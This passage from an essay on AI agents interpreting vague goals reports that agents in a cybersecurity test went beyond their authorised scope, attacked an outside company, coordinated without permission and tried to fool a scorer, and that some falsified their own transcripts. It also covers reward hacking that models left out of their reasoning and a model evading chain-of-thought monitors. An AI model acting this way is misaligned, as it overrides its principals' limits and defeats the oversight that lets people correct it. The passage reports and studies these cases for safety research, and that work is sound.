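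They also asked three models to judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. The o3 judge accepted it because it contained no falsehoods. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The two judges disagreed about what accuracy requires, which the Model Spec didn't settle. Another request concerned charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and the other the market, and both failed the requirement to take an objective point of view, though it's hard to say what an objective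 answer would have looked like.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%. These figures count a single dissenting model as disagreement, and some of the disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all, since a response such as a soup recipe gives no indication either way of a desire for humanity's benefit.

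He and colleagues then told the models to read the rules either narrowly, according to their text, or broadly, in light of their purpose. Where the two methods led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict a model gave without guidance. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though this varied from rule to rule. Their verdicts were mostly closer to Fuller's position than to Schauer's, although the rules they were applying did not specify a broad reading.

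A broad reading can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger has mentioned that the city is under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple ask for the lobby, GPT-4 locks them in the lift for their safety. It lets them out once it judges that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

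### Variation that isn't judgement

Some differences between readings have nothing to do with values. Judge Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models are consistent enough to be used this way. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked about each in nine ways. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once.

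GPT-4 was the steadiest, changing its answer no more than once in nine on about half of the scenarios. On its best phrasing, its probabilities predicted the majority view of ordinary Americans 83% of the time, while always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. One of its odd mistakes involved a sculptor who filled her bath with paint, which damaged her walls when the bath cracked. Only 17% of people thought that her policy's cover for "escape of water" applied, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying.

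Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and the largest open ones had 70 billion parameters. Some of the phrasings contain double negatives that confuse people too. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. But they show that a model's reading can change without the model weighing anything differently, since swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" alters neither the policy nor its purpose.

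Newer models are still sensitive to context. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. The models judged 500 conversations against each rule alone and against the whole set. For 65–79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts differed significantly between the two settings, and the models were nearly always more lenient when given the whole set. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and to try it for a few weeks. Claude found a breach of the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no breach of any rule when given all 57. All six models were also less likely to find a breach of a rule against pursuing objectives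 other than the given ones when they saw that rule with the others.

Liao and colleagues count a model as inconsistent when its verdict on a whole set of rules doesn't match its separate verdicts on each rule, where breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set. Inconsistency rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of this rise occurs because more rules give the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model wrongly found a breach of each rule 1% of the time, independently, it would find at least one false breach in 2% of conversations with two rules and in 44% with 57. When the verdicts conflict, the mistake could therefore be in the separate verdicts rather than the verdict on the whole set.

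Lawyers are supposed to read a provision in light of the whole text, so reading a rule more leniently in context isn't necessarily an error. But a court that reads one provision in light of another usually explains how they interact, whereas the models became more lenient without anyone deciding that they should. This matters if a developer meant a rule to be absolute, because adding another rule about warmth or brevity might weaken it.

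### Settling the question in advance

Developers can reduce disagreement by rewriting their rules. In a study by He and colleagues, a model revised five contentious rules until twelve methods of reading them led to nearly the same verdicts. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the verdicts agree. For the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after the model replaced the duty to minimise threats with a duty to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm.

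Another rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revised version only forbids promoting or condoning them. The revision is less demanding, since a response that doesn't mention torture satisfies it but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals nonetheless saw no substantial change in meaning. Agreement on the revised rule came partly from a value judgement made in the redrafting, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what a rule's author intended.

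Buyl and colleagues expect a longer list of principles to leave fewer cases undecided but create more conflicts. They expect more specific principles to conflict less often but leave more cases undecided. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Caputo proposes combining a hierarchy of principles with precedents, which are approved answers to borderline cases. Higher principles would guide the reading of lower ones, as in Ronald Dworkin's theory of law, and the precedents would gradually fill in the open texture that Hart described. This would make readings more predictable, but somebody would still have to approve the precedents, and a new case can resemble two precedents with different answers.

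Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, concludes that no list of principles can fully determine how a system should act, because the system still has to decide which principle prevails and what to do when none clearly applies. He wants developers to give these choices some structure, so that people can trace and criticise them.

### From value-laden to human

None of this yet shows that a person must make each reading. Human clerks, judges and annotators make value-laden readings all the time. A manager who tells a new assistant to pick out the urgent letters doesn't specify how much worse it is to miss an urgent letter than to flag an ordinary one either, and nobody thinks she should have opened the letters herself. Human readers also often disagreed about the same policy in Waldon and colleagues' insurance survey, which supplied the human answers for Purushothama and colleagues.

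The assistant in this comparison is a person, so the comparison shows that the principal can leave value-laden readings to someone else, but not that she can leave them to a machine. Concluding that a person must make a reading because it involves values requires a further premise about what people contribute that a system doesn't.

One candidate is legitimacy, the idea that a decision about other people's interests needs the right kind of authority behind it. Buyl and colleagues describe discretion over ethical and legal norms as an enormous delegation of power, acceptable only with the sort of controls that courts have developed over centuries. The rules themselves also need legitimacy. Ordinary lawmaking is supported by elections, judicial review and public records, and according to He and colleagues, even the projects that invite the public to write principles for AI have nothing comparable.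 These are good reasons to care who writes the rules and who can overturn an interpretation, but they don't imply that a person must do the interpreting. Buyl and colleagues ask instead for human review and oversight, clear frameworks and transparency.

In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) argues that a model's reading of a text should count only as a proposal, and that accountable people should keep the interpretive judgement wherever somebody owes a justification. He worries that readers will take a fluent answer for the settled meaning, without knowing which sources and values it depends on or which other readings were defensible. The argument is strongest in the settings he has in mind, which are courts, classrooms and public policy. A litigant, for example, is entitled to reasons from someone who can answer for them. The argument is weaker for a task like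 managing an inbox. Even in court, a judge could arguably answer for a reading she didn't produce herself, provided she has examined it properly. Whether that is enough depends on the wider reasons for human authority and on what her examination involves in practice.

A third premise concerns scale. Buyl and colleagues note that precedent develops case by case, which leaves time for correction, whereas a model's discretion can spread across millions of interactions as soon as a company releases the model. Suppose a thousand managers each have a human assistant who flags urgent messages. Some assistants will flag too much and others too little, so one may flag a message that another would overlook. If all thousand managers instead use the same model with a threshold of 0.5, none of them will get a flag for a message with a 20% chance of being urgent, and the people who write such messages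 will lose out every time.

The premise needs qualifying, since models from different developers have different priorities and a single model may answer differently when the wording changes. Scale also makes a bias easier to find and correct. An auditor can put the same 200 messages to the model a hundred times and estimate the ratio it is using, which she could hardly do with a thousand assistants. The developer can then change the ratio for every office at once. If scale is the worry, someone with the authority to set the ratio should set it openly and check that the model keeps to it, which would cost far less than paying a person to read every message.

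## Can anyone tell how a system has read its goal?

An auditor who knows how a model weighs false alarms against missed emergencies still can't tell a manager why her agent passed over a particular message. The agent may have misunderstood the message or what she wanted, or it may have had a good reason she doesn't know about. Opacity means the people concerned can't find out which, and it has several sources.

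### Four sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) gives three reasons why people may be unable to tell how a system works. Companies and governments keep some systems secret, to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming them. Most people also lack the expertise to read code, so they would learn little even if the owner published the whole system. Finally, a model that has learned from data can be too complex for even experts to understand in human terms. One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain that she recognises an 8 by its two loops. The network's internal units don't correspond to parts like loops, so an engineer can inspect every number in it without finding an explanation like that.

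An auditor who promises confidentiality can overcome secrecy, and a user without expertise can hire someone who has it, but neither helps much with complexity.

Agents add a fourth source, because their reading of a goal isn't fixed. The software around a language model usually picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model calculates, so the same request can lead to different readings on different runs. An agent with a memory also brings notes from earlier tasks to each new one. Davidovic argues that leaving the interpretation of rules to such a model adds a new type of opacity to the kind any deep neural network has. Even an engineer who understood the model perfectly would need to know what its memory held at the time.

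### Two tenants, one smell

Suppose the manager looks after rented flats, and her agent flags any message with more than a 10% chance of being urgent. One morning, two tenants report an odd smell near the boiler. The agent flags the first message and files the second under routine repairs.

The agent has a note from November that the second tenant reported a similar smell, which turned out to be fresh paint, so it gives his new message a 5% chance of being urgent and the other tenant's message a 15% chance. The manager has forgotten about the paint, so she sees two identical messages with different results. Davidovic describes this difficulty in the military case. When an agent treats two apparently similar situations differently, an observer can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or knew more than the observer did.

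If the manager could see the note, she might decide that one false alarm in November is a poor reason to ignore a possible gas leak. A deployer can therefore reduce this kind of opacity by recording which notes an agent retrieved for each decision.

Such a record shows that the note was available to the agent, but not that it changed what the agent did. To test that, someone could run the agent 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent flagged the second message 3 times with the note and 19 times without it, the note almost certainly caused the difference. This test takes 40 runs for one message, and it only works if someone already suspects the note.

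### What a chain of thought reveals

Reading the agent's own account would be much easier. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In the folder example, the chain of thought might include a line such as "the disk is nearly full, so the user probably wants space". The researcher could learn from that line how the agent had understood "clean up", provided the line reflected what actually led the agent to delete her recordings.

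Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using the same kind of comparison as with the boiler note. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Others were suspect, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers looked for an acknowledgement of this in the chain of thought.

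Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left the hint out, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed the hint. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could exploit a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

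The study tested early-2025 models on questions they could often answer correctly without writing anything down. On a long task, a model may have to work through the problem in its chain of thought, much as a person needs paper for long division, which would leave more of its reasoning for a reader to find. The study is therefore good evidence that a chain of thought can omit something that changed the outcome, but weaker evidence about how often this happens when an agent works on a task for several hours.

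A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete account. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if it contains enough for an observer to catch misbehaviour. If a model mentions taking a forbidden shortcut but gives a false reason for it, its chain of thought is unfaithful, but an observer can still catch the misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

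The fragility has since become measurable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, acknowledges that monitorability is lower than it was for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It evaded monitoring in some tests where researchers pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests. The company has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which it takes to suggest that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

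The system card, the longer technical document that *Safety overview* summarises, also reports the decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes its finding that monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's across most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year the method will very probably be unable to do the job that developers now give it. The forecast is based on one pair of models, but others share the worry. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune, for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that their main concern was the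 precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

These tests measure whether an observer can catch misbehaviour, and an honest misreading isn't misbehaviour. An agent that takes "clean up" to mean "free some space" isn't hiding anything, so its chain of thought may be more revealing than Astra's scores suggest. But it may never write the assumption down, because it didn't consider another reading. Li and colleagues prove in a formal model that a system's own record may fail to reveal drift from its goal, so the record can be uninformative even when the agent hides nothing.

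### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a rare detailed attempt to work out afterwards what a large group of agents took their goal to be.

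The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

The instructions left little room for interpretation. Under them, an agent would fail if it used anything other than the specified flaw. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag without using the flaw. They had also read the paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got the flag. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by handing it in. Instead, they spent days planning how to fool the scorer they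 imagined, and their search for information about it led to the attack.

METR had AI agents classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
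| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For around 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer. This fits the agents' behaviour, because they kept looking for ways to disguise where the flag came from. They would have had no reason to do so if they had thought the flag was enough.

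The transcripts also contain strong evidence that agents often recognised they had gone beyond the scope of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one refused to join. METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

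So the agents seem to have understood the instructions. They could identify what OpenAI had authorised, but worked towards a passing score anyway. If someone had asked them only what the task allowed, they might have answered correctly.

METR thinks agents on the board may have taken requests from one another as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that explains their behaviour, some may have been treating the group as a second principal. Many also had no clear idea how the attack would help, and joined it in the broad hope of finding something useful. There may be no precise answer to what such an agent took its goal to be, however good the records are.

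### How far METR trusts its own account

METR is most confident about the completeness of its data. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimates that its transcripts cover well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board by author, and a bit over 90% after accounting for missing stretches. METR needed three visits to reach this coverage. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. Until the third visit, the investigators also mistook "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, for a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name.

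They are less confident about what the data mean. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made errors that nobody caught for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. It once described an agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was malicious. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

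About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on Sol, and METR can't rule out that Sol misled it. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found this in about 7% of them, always as small and obvious tests, but may have missed subtler cases. METR also didn't have time to check the classification of reasons in detail. It is less sure of its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

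Every source of opacity contributes here. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The messages were in a shorthand that even specialists struggled to follow without context. Davidovic had predicted that people could oversee agents of this kind only through other agents, which would also have to interpret the evidence. METR's reliance on Sol supports her prediction for incidents on this scale. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. A log of one afternoon's work on a project folder is far easier to read, and the researcher could probably go through it herself.

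METR also left out how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Without one, it is hard to predict whether other agents will do the same when given an impossible task.

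### People don't always know their reasons either

Any criticism of AI agents for this opacity should take into account that people can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most didn't notice, and readily gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

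A human assistant who deleted the recordings might therefore sincerely give a false explanation. If people delegate to assistants like that every day, an agent's unreliable chain of thought isn't enough reason to rule out delegating to it.

The usual reply is that a person's explanation is part of a longer relationship. The researcher can question her assistant, compare his answers with what he told a colleague, and ask what he would have done if there had been no transcripts. He can also promise never to delete recordings without asking. She can hold him to that promise even if he is wrong about why he deleted them last time, and he has a reason to keep it because he may lose her trust or his job if he breaks it.

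The reply is stronger for undertakings and sanctions than for questions. In some ways, an agent is easier to question than a person, since an investigator can repeat a case and change one detail at a time. But the investigator needs access to the model. METR couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and restricted it. A model's answer to a later question is also new text, which may have little to do with what produced the original action.

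An agent can also write "I will always ask first", but it won't necessarily remember this in the next session, and it has no job to lose. A deployer can take away its permission to delete files, which is more dependable than a promise but only covers actions that someone has thought of. Developers can penalise a model during training, but this carries a risk. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. People also hide things from a boss who punishes them, but an employer can usually punish the act without training the employee's private thoughts. Developers who want chains of thought to stay informative have to keep them similarly separate from the penalties for what the model does.

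### Measuring reliability without an explanation

If explanations are so doubtful, it may be better to measure how often a system gets things right. Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of its workings. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective.

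Astra is a good test of the idea, because its behaviour improved as its reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that it stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. On this evidence, a user would reasonably choose Astra over Sol, unless the monitor that raised the flags relied heavily on the chain of thought. In that case, some of the drop in flags could come from Astra's chain of thought revealing less.

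A reliability figure also needs a large, representative sample. If an agent cleans up 300 test folders without a serious misreading, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 folders. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 folders without a serious misreading. The test folders and the agent's memory would also have to resemble those in use, because results from an agent that starts every test with an empty memory may not apply to one with six months of notes about paint and boilers.

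Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Aspirin's testers could ask patients whether the headache had gone. The agents in the ExploitGym tests were trying to get a passing score without doing the task, and if one had succeeded, an automatic score would have counted it as reliable. Someone would have had to examine what the agent did to find the mistake. The actions alone might be enough to reveal it, even without a faithful chain of thought.

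Opacity is therefore a weak objection to delegating a task like sorting messages, where the manager can check a sample and most mistakes do little harm. It is a stronger objection to letting an agent delete the only copies of something, because a serious error may be too rare to show up in testing, and an explanation beforehand might be the only warning. A reliable system can also fail to give people the reasons they are owed. If the second tenant's boiler really was leaking, he will want to know why nobody came, and learning that the agent is right about 98% of messages won't help him much. Davidovic also fears that opacity will make it harder to hold anyone responsible when things go wrong.

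## Why should people keep the judgement?

Being able to hold somebody responsible is one of at least six reasons to keep people in charge of what a goal means. Suppose the manager of the rented flats tells her agent to "sort out the arrears". Forty tenants are behind with their rent, and one of them has missed three payments because he is in hospital. The agent could send reminders, offer payment plans or start eviction proceedings, and any of these would fit her instruction. Most people would want a person involved before the man in hospital loses his home, but they would give different reasons, and what that person has to do depends on the reason.

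| Reason | What a person has to do about the arrears | Could a better system take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Catch mistakes, such as a payment credited to the wrong flat | Yes, once it catches more of them than she does |
| Traceable responsibility | Accept beforehand that she will answer for the notices, and have the power to stop them | Only if a system could itself be responsible |
| The tenant's dignity | Consider his case before he loses his home | Disputed |
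| Stable institutions | Be visible enough for tenants to trust the process | Yes, if tenants came to trust the system |
| Legitimacy | Set the policy on evictions, or answer to whoever sets it, and hear objections | Not merely by deciding better |
| Skill | Handle enough cases to be able to take over | No, since the aim is to keep her able |

These reasons can conflict. If a second program compares every notice with the bank statements and catches more errors than the manager does, safety is a reason to take her off that job. The firm could make responsibility traceable by naming a director who never reads a notice, provided she knows enough about the agent's record to justify relying on the agent. That would not help the man in hospital, who wants somebody to consider his case. Trust is the most awkward reason, because a person who signs every letter and changes none of them may reassure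 the tenants just as well as one who reads them. Nobody can tell whether the firm has provided "human judgement" until somebody specifies what it is for.

### Calculating and judging

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made one of the best-known arguments against handing such decisions to machines. In 1966, he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Ten years later, he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

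*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces this contrast partly to Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the officials behind the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". Those officials were people, so the contrast between judging and calculating is not simply one between people and machines. A manager who evicts everyone more than sixty days behind on rent, because that is the rule in her spreadsheet, is also calculating, so keeping her in her job does not keep any judgement in the process.

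Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to Weizenbaum's book of the same name, summarizes the book's case as the claim that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. Weizenbaum himself was more careful. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy accused him of claiming that computers can't reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He had also called it wrong to argue from present ignorance alone that computers will never be able to do something.

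*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes at length a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but holds that people ought not to give them such tasks. He gives two reasons. The first is that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". Because he says "now", this is a claim about 1976 and can be checked again. The second is that even a correct decision by a computer would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". If he is right about this, making computers more accurate would not answer the objection.

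The second claim needs support, and Weizenbaum offers some in his reply to McCarthy. He argues that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. This was more convincing before language models. A present-day model's training text covers debt, illness and losing a home, which is much closer to a human education than that of any system Weizenbaum could have examined. But the model has never owed rent or been ill. That matters if a good decision about the tenant requires the decider to be vulnerable to such things as well as know about them.

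McCarthy saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, but harms both the patient and the surgeon. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. This prediction may be wrong, but enough people now turn to chatbots for emotional support that researchers can test it.

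### Smith's conditions for judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made the contrast more exact in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning": manipulating representations, however cleverly. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith defines judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. The Philosophy Now article *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* likens judgement to phronesis, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom.

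Smith's Scientific American essay, *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out what judgement requires. He observes that people entrust children to adults because a child left in charge might allow a catastrophe and then protest, "But I did everything you said!" Instructions, like contracts, have gaps. An agent that fills them sensibly already does better than that child, so Smith needs further conditions to show that it still isn't exercising judgement.

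A system with judgement must be able to tell appearance from reality and defer to reality. If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had knocked the desk, or that there was an earthquake. He wouldn't believe his eyes, because impossible things don't happen. The system must also be able to question the categories it uses to describe the world. Finally, it must have something at stake and care about what it is thinking about.

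The conditions about reality and categories concern what a system can do, so they need checking against current systems. An agent can open a file or repeat a search when something looks odd. Davidovic expects that an agent on the battlefield could infer that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph probably come from the same vehicle, measured from different angles and delays. Earlier software needed a separate rule for each pair of sensors. Her example is hypothetical, but it involves the same kind of inference as Smith's about the cup.

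Other advances affect Smith's argument less than they seem to. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) note in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts written by AI, with supporting proofs, on 6 October 2026. Smith predicted that AI would produce world-changing reckoning systems, so he could accept such advances as reckoning. His claim that nothing in AI "as currently conceived" comes close to judgement could more easily become outdated, because it concerns the designs that existed when he made it.

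The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a better test of the condition about caring. Many of them knew the limits of their task but did not treat them as binding, which Smith would call a lack of commitment. This doesn't prove that machines can't be committed, since people also knowingly break rules to pass a test, and not every agent joined in. Behaviour can show whether a system keeps its commitments, but there is no agreed test for whether anything matters to it.

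A practical manager might not mind an agent's indifference. If the agent reliably did what a caring person would do about the arrears, the tenants would receive the same letters.

### A correct decision that nobody took on

The most developed recent argument that human judgement would still matter is Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. It begins with the view she wants to answer, that people are biased and make mistakes, so if machines can treat people more fairly, perhaps we do one another a disservice by not handing decisions to them.

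She first doubts that machines are as impartial as this assumes. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms. People also choose a system's training data, its thresholds and what counts as success, so their values still shape the results, but the people affected can't see them. Better design might reduce these problems, but her main argument would still hold.

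Susienka's argument concerns high-stakes decisions between people who already have duties to each other, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. She takes the idea of recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a moral agent, from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. When the decision is a life sentence, or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, she holds that this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That person must endorse the decision for this particular individual, aware of what it will do to his life. An official who only reports a system's output hasn't done so, even if human experts would have reached the same decision. Her concern is that nobody may have taken on a decision, even a correct one, which differs from the usual concern that nobody is to blame when something goes wrong.

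She accepts that some AI systems are agents in a thin sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she thinks they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that a judge shares with a defendant. Even if a future system could bear the responsibility, people would still have to ask whether they should pass their duties to something outside the relationships that created those duties.

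One of her supporting points applies better to COMPAS than to a language-model agent. She objects that a statistical system judges a person by his postcode or by what happened to people like him, when he deserves a judgement about his own case. But an agent can read the tenant's whole file, including the letter from the hospital, and write a decision that discusses his circumstances. Human judges and doctors also rely on what usually happens. Her central point doesn't depend on this contrast, because a decision can address a person's own case without anyone having taken responsibility for it.

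A more serious difficulty is that many human decisions fail Susienka's test. A manager who signs forty eviction notices in a morning hasn't borne much of the weight of deciding. Susienka fears that resorting to machines means giving up on doing better, and would presumably want managers to have more time, but that does little for a tenant whose manager is rushed now. Susienka also allows that people who have suffered repeated bias may prefer a decision by AI, and doesn't want to stop them. If so, the tenant has a claim to a human decision, but he can waive it.

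Her other argument concerns the people who decide, so he can't waive it. The philosopher John Dewey thought that democracy breaks down when citizens feel that their contribution doesn't count and so lose their sense of effective responsibility. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her may begin to doubt the law behind it. If a system imposes the sentence, nobody has that experience, and the law may go unquestioned for longer. An agent could report that a rule produces harsh results, but somebody would still have to read the report and feel obliged to act on it.

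All of this applies to vague goals, though not to temporary files in a project folder. Interpreting a vague goal can involve a grave decision that nobody meant to delegate. The manager who typed "sort out the arrears" hadn't decided to evict anyone. If her agent takes the phrase to include eviction, it decides about the tenant's home as one step in a plan. She could prevent this by adding to the goal that the agent must refer all evictions to her.

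### When people judge worse

Sceptics can point to decades of evidence against human judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined bail decisions in New York City. In its simulation, an algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people than the judges had.

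Evidence like this lets us estimate the harm from following the dignity argument. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 tenants in arrears, the manager would wrongly start eviction proceedings against 80 and an AI agent against 50. Leaving the decision with the manager would then mean that 30 more people wrongly face losing their homes. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option, all things considered. Anyone who still insists on a human decision should be able to justify that choice to the people it would harm.

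The trade-off need not apply to all 1,000 cases. The agent could handle the reminders and payment plans and refer only the tenants it would evict to the manager, so she would have time to hear each of them. She might correct the agent's mistakes or add her own, depending on how she uses its recommendation.

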